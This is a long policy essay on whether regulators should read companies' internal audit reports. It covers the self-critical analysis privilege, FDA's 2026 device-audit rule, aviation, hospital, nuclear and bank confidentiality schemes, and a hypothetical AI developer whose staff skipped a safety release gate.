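Many judges now treat the privilege as nearly dead. The blog Presnell on Privileges reported its rejection in Illinois, where a federal judge in *Lund v. City of Rockford* (2017) called it "moribund" and hoped to have ended it, at least for police internal investigations. The same district court had protected the American Airlines reports 17 years earlier.

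In March 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that New York City had waited too long to claim a "peer-review privilege" for a report it had withheld on a man who died by suicide in custody. The judge added that earlier decisions had rejected such claims in civil rights cases. The law firm McGuireWoods discusses the ruling in *New York City's "Peer Review" Privilege and Alligators in the Sewers* (2026) and compares any broad protection for self-criticism, outside a few narrow and mostly medical areas, to the urban myth about the alligators.

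Lawyers still try to invoke the privilege. In *Pretrial Order No. 5* (2025), the federal trial court in Minnesota listed self-critical analysis among the grounds a party might give for withholding a document, without upholding it. In *Gavin v. Nordstrom, Inc.* (2026), the court that had decided *Bredice* ordered a department store to hand over an employee's report on a mirror that had fallen on a customer. Nordstrom claimed only the separate protection for documents prepared because of expected litigation, and lost because the report looked like ordinary business paperwork.

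This uncertainty damages a doctrine meant to encourage candor, because auditors must decide what to write long before a judge decides whether to protect it. The judge in the Amersham case weighed how badly Bracco needed the report, which PricewaterhouseCoopers could hardly have known when writing it. So even a court that favors the privilege can't give auditors much assurance if it balances interests afterwards.

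### The privilege and the skipped release gate

Suppose the invented AI company's fifth model wrote code with a security flaw, an engineer put the code into a product, and thieves used the flaw to steal customers' data. The customers sue and ask for the audit report on the skipped release gate. The auditors finished that report before anyone knew about the theft.

The company can easily show that the report is a critical self-analysis, because its own employees examined one of its own controls. The access logs don't qualify, because they existed before the audit. As the Maryland judge noted, several courts protect only the evaluative parts of a report. Under that approach, the customers would learn that 300 people had used an untested model for 19 days, but the company could withhold the "high" risk rating and the recommendation. The statement that the head of research knew about the gate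 is harder to classify. It is a fact, but the auditors learned it in confidential interviews, and it is probably what both sides care about most.

A company should not have much trouble showing a public interest either. If courts have protected airline safety reports because the public benefits from the information in them, a company can plausibly argue that the public also benefits when it discovers that staff are bypassing tests for dangerous capabilities.

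It is much more doubtful whether discovery would curtail the flow of information. The board had approved the audit as part of an annual schedule, and the company had its own reasons for wanting to know whether the gate worked. A judge who followed the Ninth Circuit would expect the audit to go ahead regardless. The company's best answer is that the two engineers would have kept quiet about the head of research if they had expected disclosure. To prove this, it might have to call them as witnesses, and the customers' lawyers could then ask what they knew.

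A developer has kept an audit report confidential if only its senior management and board have seen it. Giving a copy to an outside evaluator such as METR could weaken the developer's claim to the privilege, even if METR promised secrecy. A developer that wanted to keep the privilege would therefore have a reason to show its audits to fewer outsiders.

Even if the company met all four conditions, it would lose in the Ninth Circuit because the review was voluntary, routine and done before the accident. It might do better if a law had required the audit, since the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that it may be unfair to make a company surrender "self-damning assessments" that the government forced it to write. That argument would not help in California's state courts. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), Vibeke Cloud sued Litton Industries over a promotion allegedly denied because of gender, and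 sought the critical analyses of its employment practices that federal rules required of contractors. The California Court of Appeal ordered Litton to produce them because California judges cannot create privileges, and self-critical analysis is not among the 13 in the state's Evidence Code. This matters more for AI than for most industries because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

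### Asking the legislature

The Supreme Court had also said that balancing such interests was mainly a job for legislatures, and legislatures have done it for hospitals. By 1995, according to a report in the Environmental Law Reporter, most states had laws that shielded peer reviews of patient care from discovery. In *Cloud*, the California judges cited their state's protection for medical peer review as evidence that lawmakers knew how to protect self-criticism when they wanted to.

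The District of Columbia passed its law partly to codify *Bredice*. The version that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (1989) quoted covers the minutes, analyses, findings and reports of hospital review committees in civil and administrative proceedings, unless the other side shows "extraordinary necessity". It doesn't cover patients' primary health records or statements made to the committee. An AI audit law with the same wording would protect the auditors' conclusions about the release gate but not what the two engineers told them, although the engineers may have more reason to be afraid than the auditors.

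Peer-review laws generally do not let hospitals hide the underlying facts. In *Ervin v. Howard University* (2006), a judge read a disputed report privately and concluded that much of what the hospital had blacked out came from its normal daily work, not from peer review. The judge cited a Florida decision under which witnesses must tell a court what they know but cannot say whether they told the peer-review committee. *Is Your Root Cause Analysis Protected from Discovery?* (Paradies, 2026) describes a similar distinction in a Kentucky case. After a patient's fall, the hospital could withhold its analysis of the causes under state peer-review law and the federal Patient Safety Act, but the court treated the incident report differently.

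The protection can also depend on whom the patient sues. *Legal Privilege for Medical Care Review Committees*, a text from the LSU Law Center, explains that committee reports are often unavailable in a suit against the doctor under review, but that it is unclear whether they would be available in a suit against the hospital for negligently letting that doctor practice there. A state privilege also does not automatically apply to claims under federal law, where federal judges decide what to protect.

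Business privileges tend to be narrower. The judge in the grand jury case mentioned a Maryland law that protects certain reviews of bank loans, but only in civil actions. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that a Massachusetts legislative committee had endorsed a bill to protect insurers' compliance audits from discovery in civil suits. An insurance lobbyist said the bill would let companies audit themselves without "creating a road map for trial lawyers", much as employers had complained to OSHA about a road map for inspectors. The bill would have left documents from before the audit open to discovery.

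Both courts and legislatures have granted privileges for environmental audits, in which a company checks its own compliance with pollution rules. According to Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, a federal judge in Florida applied the judicial privilege in 1994 to a company's after-the-fact reports on contamination. Since the early 1990s, some states have written privileges for such audits into law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has preferred to offer smaller penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. This policy is not a privilege, because it requires disclosure.

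A statute can specify in advance which documents it protects, which answers the complaint about uncertainty better than any court has. The legislature would still have to decide what to do about fraud. The Ninth Circuit warned that a privilege for product safety reviews would obstruct claims that a manufacturer had knowingly concealed a danger, and gave cigarettes as an example. Without an exception for fraud, the law would be most valuable to the companies with the most to hide. But if the legislature makes an exception, plaintiffs will allege fraud to get the reports, and judges will have to read many of them to decide whether the allegation is plausible.

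Nobody appears to have proposed a self-critical analysis privilege for AI or algorithmic audits. The nearest proposals are safe harbors, which protect people from some of the legal consequences of what they do or disclose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes one for independent researchers who test AI systems, not for companies that audit themselves. The RISE Act of 2025, a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil liability for certain errors. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, the NTIA, a U.S. Commerce Department agency, treats it as partly a benefit that AI accountability information can help people bring cases.

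*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of the skipped gate. It describes reduced penalties or immunity for a company that discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. A developer might want both this safe harbor and a privilege, but could find them hard to combine. It would have to disclose the skipped gate to earn the safe harbor, and if it did so by handing over the audit report, it might lose the confidentiality that the privilege depends on.

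## The case for reading internal audits

Medical devices are the natural test of whether regulators should read internal audits, because FDA declined to read device makers' reports for decades and then reversed itself. Until February 2026, section 820.180(c) of the device regulation kept inspectors from seeing internal audit reports, manufacturers' audits of their suppliers, and records of management reviews, the meetings where senior managers consider whether the company's quality system works. The management review records matter because they can show how executives responded to the auditors' findings.

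FDA removed the exception in a rule that it published on 2 February 2024 and that took effect on 2 February 2026. The rule's main purpose was to adopt ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems that many other countries' regulators already use. FDA called the result the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR). ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to audit themselves and has no exception that keeps the results from inspectors. FDA kept or added several of its own provisions on records, including a reminder that it protects the confidentiality of records it receives, so it could have kept the exception too and chose not to.

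### The exchange in Comment 55

Many people objected while the rule was still a proposal, and FDA answered them together under the heading "Comment 55". Most wanted to keep the exception, and others asked whether inspectors would now see the records. Several worried that without the exception, audit and management review reports would not "continue to be complete and/or useful". FDA had originally chosen not to read the reports for much the same reason.

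FDA disagreed. It wanted its rules to match those of other countries, where manufacturers had no such exception. Companies already had to show these records to foreign regulators and to the private organizations that audit them under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a voluntary scheme in which one audit serves several countries' regulators. Companies keep the records anyway, so handing them over would not be a large burden. FDA's inspectors had also long been able to see complaints, records of defective products, and any corrective action that followed an audit.

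Most of this answers a different objection. Matching other countries' rules may be a good reason for the change, but that reason would hold even if the change made every audit report worthless. The point about burden concerns the work of finding and producing files, and FDA's summary of the comments mentions no one who complained about that. The point about underlying data is relevant but awkward for FDA. If inspectors could already see nearly everything, they had little to gain from the reports. They also couldn't see everything, because when management ignored a finding, there was no corrective action for them to look at.

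FDA mentioned the other outside readers only to show that companies would not be "additionally burdened". It could also have used them to answer the concern about candor, since some manufacturers have shown their audits to outsiders for years, and somebody would probably have noticed if the audits had become useless as a result. But FDA didn't make that argument, and it offered no evidence about what those manufacturers' reports were like.

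The argument has other weaknesses. Companies have less to fear from showing an internal audit to an MDSAP auditor than to FDA, which can take them to court. The auditor must alert regulators within five working days to fraud, counterfeit products or a threat to public health, but most findings in an audit report involve none of these. FDA also generally skips routine inspections of companies that take part in MDSAP, so its routine inspectors will mostly visit companies outside the program, including some that may never have shown an internal audit to anyone. The commenters' worry is most plausible for these companies, and FDA's reply does the least to answer it there.

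FDA added that robust audits are "fundamental to the culture of quality" it expects from companies. The commenters presumably wanted the same thing. I think FDA responded well to the worry about burden but barely addressed the worry about candor.

### A stronger argument than FDA's

The best argument for access is that it helps inspectors find faults that management knows about and doesn't fix, which is where the old policy was weakest. An inspector can now follow a finding from the audit report to the management review and then to the corrective action, or see where it stopped. At the invented AI developer, an inspector could use the same method to find out whether anyone senior had objected on learning that the head of research knew about the release gate.

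FDA says it wants to judge companies in roughly this way. At a town hall on 1 April 2026, FDA official Kimberly Lewandowski-Walker said that inspectors look for a culture of quality in a company's decisions and actions, and that companies need not write special documents about it (transcript in FDA, 2026). It's hard to see how an inspector could do this well without records of how executives respond to bad news.

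Regulator access can also lead companies to fix problems even if no inspector reads their audit reports. *Where Our Auditors Are Finding QMSR Compliance Gaps* (2026), by The FDA Group, a consultancy that sells help with inspections, warns device makers that an unresolved audit finding is now "a roadmap an investigator can follow straight to a 483". (A Form 483 is the list of problems that an FDA inspector gives a company after a visit.) It advises them to resolve their findings and not to water down their audits. A company can make its audit findings fairly harmless to itself by fixing the problems they describe, which also benefits patients.

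In the earlier example of 40 recorded faults, management would have a new reason to repair the eight it had been ignoring, but auditors would also have a new reason to leave those eight out of their reports. Both effects depend on what people expect, so they can begin before an inspector reads any report, and how often FDA reads the reports may matter less than how often companies think it will.

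Advocates of access can also point out that it makes bland reports risky. An inspector who finds 60 complaints about cracked pump housings, and then an audit of complaint handling with no findings, will want to know why the auditors found nothing. The FDA Group's *QMSR Inspections* tells the firm's clients that a clean audit history is no longer automatically reassuring, because it can mean that the audits aren't rigorous enough. Keisha Thomas, an FDA compliance official, said at the town hall that if design flaws lead to a major recall, inspectors may want to see how the company had audited its design process. Under the old exception, a company whose auditors had missed the flaw or played it down had less reason to worry about such scrutiny.

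This only works for faults that leave traces elsewhere, such as complaints or recalls. A shortcut that two engineers mention in an interview may leave none, and an auditor could omit it with little risk that an inspector would notice.

Device makers can't give up audits to avoid scrutiny, because the rule requires them, but they may have some room to do less. Tonya Wilbon, another FDA official at the town hall, explained that a manufacturer must follow its own written audit procedure, so if it promises extra audits, it has to do them. A company worried about inspectors could respond by promising less. An inspector might object to a very thin procedure, but probably wouldn't notice if a company dropped an audit it was never required to do.

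But regulator access may also lead some companies to write more down. The FDA Group warned manufacturers that informal emails or notes from a phone call will not be adequate as supplier "audit reports" now that FDA can ask for them. A better record of a supplier's faults is more candid, at least if the formal report includes the caller's frank remarks.

### What inspectors may open

FDA released its instructions to inspectors, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (Compliance Program 7382.850), on 30 January 2026, three days before the rule took effect. The program divides a company's quality system into six areas and each area into elements. "Internal Audits" is one of ten elements in the area that covers measurement, analysis and improvement.

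An inspector must examine that element when FDA inspects a company with no history of FDA inspections or MDSAP audits, and when FDA is deciding whether to approve a new device that needs full premarket approval. On most other visits, including for-cause inspections, the inspector chooses at least one element from each area, and could choose complaint handling and never ask about audits. An inspector might therefore not read the audit reports of a company under suspicion, but would have to read those of a newcomer with no known problems. This difference makes sense because an inspector on a for-cause visit already has something to investigate, whereas one on a first visit needs to find out whether the whole system works. An inspector who finds problems can also add elements.

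An inspector could examine internal audits without reading the reports, by checking only the schedule, the auditors' independence and the written procedure. Thomas told the town hall that FDA expects inspectors to review the audit "processes" on first visits and preapproval visits, and that on other visits they may review the records, depending on the focus of the inspection. Lenz (2026), in *Another QMSR Town Hall*, took this to mean that inspectors will request the records on first and preapproval visits.

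*The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (King & Spalding, 2026) points out that the compliance program does not state the change of policy outright. FDA states it most plainly on a page of questions and answers, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), where it answers "Yes" when asked whether it intends to review the records that used to be exempt.

If a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, US law treats the devices made there as adulterated, the same label it applies to products made under bad conditions. FDA can also demand records it could inspect in person, either before a visit or instead of one. That power presumably now extends to device makers' audit reports.

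Inspectors can also read older records. Thomas said that those from before 2 February 2026 are "still fair game". An inspector in 2027 may therefore read a report that an auditor wrote bluntly in 2022, relying on an exception in a federal regulation. According to The FDA Group, teams that relied on the exception did write their audits bluntly, "because candor had no downside". This is a consultancy's impression of its clients, but it is some evidence that the old policy did what FDA wanted.

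The FDA could have read only the reports that companies wrote after the rule took effect. For the first few years, it would have lacked some history, including the best evidence of which problems executives had ignored. But it would have kept its word to people who had trusted it, and auditors might have been more willing to believe other regulators who promise not to read their reports.

Meanwhile, FDA has kept the older guide posted. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the agency had added a pointer to the new device rule without formally revising the policy. A device company employee who had read only the guide itself might refuse to hand over an audit report and put the company's products at legal risk. King & Spalding advised companies to tell their staff about the change so that nobody refuses by mistake.

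### Experience from February to October 2026

Lawyers raised concerns about candor almost at once. Mullen and Baumhardt (2026) wrote in *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* on 13 February that it "remains to be seen" whether companies would include less detail in their audits.

On 6 May, Thomas told a Food and Drug Law Institute conference that FDA had carried out "just north of 100" inspections under the new rule. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Thomas also said FDA needs a reason to open the audit files. One such reason would be finding violations in risk management, the process by which a company identifies and controls what could go wrong with a device.

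That sounds like OSHA's requirement of an independent basis for believing a hazard exists, but it is much weaker. Five weeks earlier, Thomas had said that FDA expects inspectors to cover audits on first visits and preapproval visits, with no suspicion needed. On other visits, inspectors use their own judgment about what counts as a reason. Another official told the April town hall that compliance programs do not bind FDA. A device maker can take some comfort from Thomas's remark, but probably couldn't use it to turn an inspector away.

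Jennifer Newberger, the lawyer who moderated the May panel, called access to internal audits a "huge change" and asked whether companies would write less openly. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer in private practice, had not yet heard anyone raise the issue and thought it was too early to tell. Jaimi Gaffe, a lawyer at Johnson & Johnson, said the company was training its staff on the change and being "more careful" with the language of internal audits, so that they present the context accurately.

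Gaffe's remark is the most direct evidence so far that access has changed what auditors write. It came from one large company, through a lawyer, three months after the new rule took effect. By then, a company that audits each department once a year would have completed about a quarter of its first round under the rule.

FDA's inspection results reveal little about audits. Craven (2026) reported in *MedCon* that up to 31 March, inspectors had cited companies most often over risk management, followed by outsourcing and purchasing. In May, Thomas presented a list for February to mid-April that also included complaint handling, device identification codes and corrective action. The FDA Group reports that about four months into the new rule, Thomas said the citations were largely the ones FDA had made before it, in a different order.

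Warning letters, which FDA sends over more serious violations, give no clearer picture. In August, FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here* (2026) discussed the first two issued under the new rule. Both cited risk management, and one went to Linemaster Switch Corporation on 27 May. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) counted twelve device warning letters from April to June that FDA had posted by 8 September. In eleven, FDA alleged that a company was selling a device without clearance or approval, which an inspector can usually establish without reading an internal audit.

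Even a much longer list of citations would not show whether access does more good than harm. An inspector who reads in an audit report that complaint handling is weak will check the complaint files, and the citation will then be for complaint handling. The count could therefore leave out a large benefit from access. Any large loss could be missing too, because inspectors cannot cite faults that nobody wrote down and they did not find.

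By October, device makers seemed to be coming around to the new rule after early nervousness, according to a senior industry executive in RAPS's *QMSR*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. They may have found that frank audits don't hurt them in inspections, and they may also have learned to write audits that they don't mind an inspector reading.

### What "more careful" could mean

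Suppose auditors at a company that makes infusion pumps find problems in the complaints department. In 2023 they might have written, "Complaint handling is out of control and nobody seems to care." After some training, they could write that nine of the 40 complaints they sampled had no recorded decision on whether to report the problem to FDA, and that all nine came from the weekend shift. Or they could write that "opportunities exist to strengthen complaint documentation".

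Both revisions are more careful than the original. The version with numbers is also more accurate and more useful, since the board can see from it how large the problem is and where to start. The version about opportunities would not worry the people who ought to be worried. If Johnson & Johnson's auditors are moving towards numbers, regulator access has improved their reports.

Even the good version may leave something out, because a report can become more precise and less candid at the same time. "Nobody seems to care" was an opinion, and perhaps an unfair one, but it could also have been the most important thing the auditors learned that week. An auditor who expects an inspector to read the report has good reason to drop judgments about attitude, since they are hard to prove and easy to quote.

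The word "context" is ambiguous in the same way. All nine complaints might have been about torn packaging, and a report that left this out would mislead an inspector. But managers also tend to offer context when they want auditors to lower a finding's rating. The FDA Group advises companies to make reports "factual and specific", which is sound advice if they do both. Seeing the training materials would help, because a course that teaches auditors to count things and cite documents is probably good for candor, while a list of words to avoid probably isn't.

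### How to compare devices with drugs

FDA began reading device makers' internal audit reports in February 2026 but still does not read drug makers' reports on routine inspections. This difference is close to an experiment. If access makes auditors less candid, device audits should have become worse relative to drug audits.

The number of findings per audit would be a poor measure, because a company that responds to access by fixing its faults would also have fewer to report. A better one is the share of serious faults that auditors recorded before anyone else discovered them. Researchers would collect faults that came to light through complaints, recalls or inspections, work out which had existed at the time of the last audit, and check how many of those were in the report. The estimated effect of access would then be:

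(device share after − device share before) − (drug share after − drug share before)

Suppose the share falls from 60% to 50% at device companies and from 62% to 60% at drug companies. The drop at drug companies is used to estimate how much the device companies' share would have fallen without the new rule, so the rule's estimated effect is −10 − (−2) = −8 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison should end its "before" period by January 2024 at the latest. Companies knew from early 2024 that the exception would end, and Thomas has confirmed that older reports are open too, so auditors may have grown careful well before February 2026. The new rule also put much more emphasis on risk management, which may have led auditors to look in new places and find more. Those extra findings could mask a loss of candor.

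The drug reports have problems too. Drug companies may discard routine audit reports once they have fixed the faults, so the surviving reports may not be typical. If companies that make both devices and drugs train all their auditors together, drug reports would change too, and the comparison would understate the effect. Researchers would also do well to exclude products such as prefilled syringes, which combine a drug with a device and fall partly under both sets of rules.

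Comparing device makers could help test for a chilling effect. When the regulator gained access to internal audits in 2026, some companies had already shown theirs to foreign regulators or private auditors for years, while others had never shown them to outsiders. A chilling effect should be larger in the second group. However, many companies in that group were probably also adopting ISO 13485 for the first time, so their audits would have changed anyway.

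FDA can't easily run the main comparison itself. It can read device reports from before and after the change, but its policy keeps it from routinely reading the drug reports needed for comparison. A company with both drug and device factories has reports of both kinds from before and after the change, if it has kept the drug reports.

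## The case for access with limits on use

Auditors mostly worry about what inspectors might do after reading the report. They might fine the company, call a prosecutor, or keep a copy that a plaintiff's lawyer can later obtain. If these risks are why auditors hold back, a regulator might be able to read internal audits without reducing candor much, as long as it agreed not to take some of these actions.

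A use restriction lets a regulator read a document but limits what the regulator may do with it. OSHA already has a narrow one. It won't use a self-audit to show that a violation was willful if the employer was promptly fixing the hazard. Some restrictions keep the regulator from punishing a company for what it reads in the report, and others keep the report from the public or plaintiffs. The US arrangements for airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and banks combine the two kinds in different ways.

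### Flight data and reports from airline staff

In the 1990s, some US airlines were analyzing data from their flight recorders to look for trends. They let inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study the results at the airlines' offices but not take copies, because once the FAA had a copy, anyone could request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to many federal records. Congress passed a law in 1996 to address this problem, and the FAA carried it out through a rule called Part 193. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) explains the rule.

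Before the FAA protects a type of information, it must find that people would provide it voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that having it helps the FAA do its job, and that keeping it confidential is consistent with the agency's safety duties. The FAA then refuses FOIA requests for it. If somebody subpoenas the information, the FAA asks the submitter whether they object, and releases it only if the FAA and the submitter both agree or a court orders it to. To get the information, other agencies must show a safety or security need and promise in writing to keep it confidential.

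The FAA may still disclose protected information for a criminal investigation, to warn of threats to aviation, or to correct a danger that "continues uncorrected". It may also publish summaries without names to explain a new rule. The protection covers only what the FAA received through the program. If a pilot reports a mistake through the program and an air traffic controller reports it separately, Part 193 does not protect the controller's report.

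Part 193 does not stop the FAA from punishing an airline over what it reads. The agency limits penalties through separate programs, such as the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which airline employees report hazards and their own mistakes. FAA's *Aviation Safety*, an earlier circular on the program, describes a committee that reads the reports, usually made up of a manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no enforcement action over the violation it describes, according to the *ASAP Client Guide* (2026), which the aviation safety company WYVERN wrote for its customers. The committee can exclude reports that involve possible crimes, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification.

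Until recently, the FAA also opened enforcement files on accepted reports that might involve a violation. Employees could reasonably have doubted a promise of no enforcement while this was happening. AIN (2023), an aviation news service, reported that the agency had stopped opening these files.

The FAA similarly forgoes enforcement if an airline finds a violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. It does so partly to encourage what its *AC 120-66C* (2020) calls "Internal Evaluation Programs", which closely resemble internal audit.

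If the FAA withdraws protection from a program, information that people submitted under that protection stays protected, unlike device makers' older audit reports.

The rule would be less useful for audits that a company must carry out and show to inspectors, because it covers only voluntary submissions. Some commenters wanted the FAA to require companies to report safety information rather than ask them to volunteer it. The FAA answered that a company under such a duty "tends to report exactly what is required and nothing more". That is a good reason to rely on voluntary reports for things the agency would otherwise never hear about, such as a pilot's near miss, but the companies with the most to hide are presumably the least likely to submit them.

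Part 193 restricts what the FAA, and others that receive the information from the FAA, may disclose. It also doesn't give airlines a privilege against plaintiffs, who can still demand the airline's own copy in a lawsuit. Sending a report to the FAA therefore adds little to the airline's exposure to lawsuits, but doesn't reduce it.

### Hospitals and patient safety organizations

Congress took a different approach to hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act created patient safety organizations, which are outside bodies but not regulators, and whose main job is to help hospitals improve. They collect and analyze reports from hospitals and other providers and send back advice.

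Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The hospital investigates, then writes an analysis of the causes for its patient safety organization and submits it. Under the Act, the patient's lawyers generally cannot obtain the analysis by subpoena or discovery, and nobody can get it through a FOIA request. Courts and agencies cannot admit it as evidence in civil or administrative proceedings, and the nurse's professional body cannot use it to discipline the nurse.

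The hospital can also give the analysis to a body that accredits it, or to FDA if an FDA-regulated product was involved, and the document remains protected after it is shared. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a version that identifies the hospital or the nurse faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act.

A prosecutor can use the analysis in a criminal case, but only after a judge has read it privately and decided that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The analysis can also be disclosed if every provider identified in it agrees. The protection never covers the patient's medical record, bills or other original records, and a hospital cannot protect a document that exists separately by sending a copy to its patient safety organization. The patient's lawyers can therefore learn what dose the nurse gave, but probably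 not the hospital's conclusions about why the nurse gave it.

The Act also bars a hospital from firing someone, or refusing to promote them, for reporting to a patient safety organization in good faith. Part 193 has no similar protection, although the FAA pointed out that a separate law protects airline employees from retaliation.

The Act is an awkward precedent for a regulator that wants to read internal audits, because it encourages candor mainly by directing hospitals' analysis to a reader who cannot punish anyone. Hospital regulators can still see original records and anything other laws require hospitals to report, but they have no general right to read the analysis and have to trust that someone else's advice is working.

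### Nuclear plants and their peers

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the companies that run US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. INPO has no legal authority and relies on peer pressure. Its standards are deliberately higher than the legal minimum. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used INPO's inspection results at the time.

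INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plants, had to read every evaluation, compare it with the NRC's own findings, and make sure the company had told the NRC about any significant safety issue. But they were not to keep the evaluation, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If an evaluation raised a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector could, with the regional administrator's agreement, ask the company what it was doing about the problem.

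This rule is the clearest example of a regulator that reads internal audit reports but limits how it uses them. It is hard to enforce, because an inspector who has read that valve maintenance is poor will probably check the valves soon afterward. That inspection is good for safety, and the company has little basis for objecting to it. The rule mainly ensures that the NRC has its own evidence before it acts.

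Inspectors who have access to reports do not necessarily read them. Until August 1990, the NRC largely let its inspectors decide whether to read INPO's evaluations. It made reading them compulsory after a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports.

INPO also writes reports on particular events at plants, and it gave the NRC copies on the condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under FOIA. The D.C. Circuit ended the dispute in 1992, ruling seven to four for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It held that an agency may withhold commercial or financial information provided voluntarily if the provider would not customarily release it to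 the public.

A year earlier, three judges of the same court had asked for testimony from "working-level employees" about how much confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO, which would have been direct evidence on the chilling effect. The full court set their decision aside without requiring the testimony, calling it "a matter of common sense" that breaking confidences would reduce cooperation.

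The secrecy has limits. As GAO explained, companies must report significant events to the NRC themselves, and those reports are public. If a license hearing depended on a disputed safety issue, the company was supposed to disclose any relevant INPO results to the licensing board. The agreements between INPO and the NRC were also not legally binding, so a company had to trust the NRC to honor them.

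### Banks and their lawyers' advice

Suppose a bank's lawyer sends an email warning that a sales practice may be illegal, and a federal examiner asks to see it. In most courts, according to the law firm K&L Gates, showing a privileged document to the government gives up the privilege against everyone. A 2006 banking law, now 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), makes an exception that lets the bank show the email to the examiner and still withhold it from customers who sue.

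The bank statute does not limit what the examiner does with the email. A parallel rule for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Privileges not affected by disclosure to the CFPB* in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes this fairly explicit, since the bank keeps its privilege against anyone "other than the CFPB". Lawyers disagree about whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged documents at all. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they cannot.

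The statute also does not make anything privileged. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's bulletin, calls it an anti-waiver rule, meaning that it preserves a privilege that exists under other law. An ordinary internal audit report may have no such privilege. A similar law for AI developers would do little to protect the report on the skipped release gate, because the auditors did not write it to obtain legal advice and could not count on the privilege for self-criticism.

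A bank can lose the protection by giving the document to an agency the statute does not list. Dorsey's *Attorney Client Privilege and the Bureau* (2012), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the list did not include the newly created CFPB. Congress has since added it, and the version quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do with It* also covers state and foreign bank supervisors.

Litigants can also obtain the examiner's notes. Judges recognize a separate privilege for bank examiners' opinions and recommendations, but only the regulator can assert it, and a party with a good enough reason can overcome it. It may not apply in a lawsuit under state law. The Yale article describes a case in which a federal judge in Kentucky held that the records of two federal bank regulators had no protection because Kentucky law gave them none. A plaintiff who couldn't get a bank's audit report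 might therefore get a summary of its worst findings from the examiner's file.

### A company decides whether to record a fault

Suppose auditors find a fault, and recording it would gain the company $2 million because managers would then fix it before it became expensive. The regulator will read the report, and there is a 30% chance that it will impose a $5 million penalty, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million. The company still gains $0.5 million on average, so it wants the auditors to record the fault.

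Now suppose plaintiffs may also get the report. If there is a 10% chance that they use it to win $50 million, recording the fault adds 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million to the company's expected cost. The total expected cost is now $6.5 million, which exceeds the $2 million gain, so the company prefers to leave the fault out.

A non-waiver rule lets the company show the report to the regulator without losing a privilege against plaintiffs. Suppose the report is privileged and the rule cuts the plaintiffs' chance to 0.5%. The company's expected cost from lawsuits falls to 0.005 × $50 million = $0.25 million, the total falls to $1.75 million, and the company once again wants the fault recorded.

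The protection has to be very strong to make this difference. If the regulator's penalty is unchanged, the company breaks even when the plaintiffs' chance is 1%, so even a cut from 10% to 2% would not lead it to put the fault in the report. In this example, a use restriction that binds only the regulator would also fail, even if it gave the company complete immunity from the regulator, because the company would still face an expected $5 million in damages.

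A penalty for leaving out known faults can also encourage companies to record them, without keeping the report secret. Under full exposure, recording the fault leaves the company $4.5 million worse off. If omitting it carries a $30 million penalty and the company has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million. That is more than the $4.5 million loss, so the company is again better off recording the fault.

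But the company now loses money whichever choice it makes, and would have been better off without the audit. Under the non-waiver rule, it still gains a little from finding the fault. A penalty for omissions therefore suits audits that the law requires in some detail, but could discourage voluntary ones. The chance of being caught also has to exceed 15%, which may be unrealistic for something that two engineers mentioned in an interview and nobody wrote down.

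The model's biggest omission is the auditor. In the model, the company decides what goes into the report, but in practice an employee writes it. The company may gain $2 million from a plain statement about the head of research, while the auditor gains nothing and loses a promotion. Rules about plaintiffs don't address this conflict. The Patient Safety Act's ban on retaliation does, but an auditor may find it very hard to prove why somebody else was promoted. On the other hand, an auditor with a professional reputation to protect may insist on recording a fault that the company would rather omit.

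The model also treats a fault as either recorded or not, although auditors can record it in language too mild to raise concern. It assumes that an unrecorded fault costs the company nothing unless someone discovers the omission, but the fault may still injure people and lead to a lawsuit. It leaves out the harm from those injuries to everyone except the company.

### Immunity for known faults

Critics object that these arrangements let companies avoid punishment by confessing. A manager could tolerate a violation for a year, then disclose it shortly before an inspector was likely to find it.

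The FAA has partly answered this objection by attaching conditions. A company must correct the violation promptly, and the committees that review employees' reports may consider how late a report arrived when deciding whether to accept it. The objection is also weaker against the nuclear arrangement, because the NRC promised only not to act on INPO's evaluations and could still punish a company based on evidence the NRC found itself. A limit on use need not give a company immunity, but it nearly does when the regulator has no realistic way to find the evidence elsewhere.

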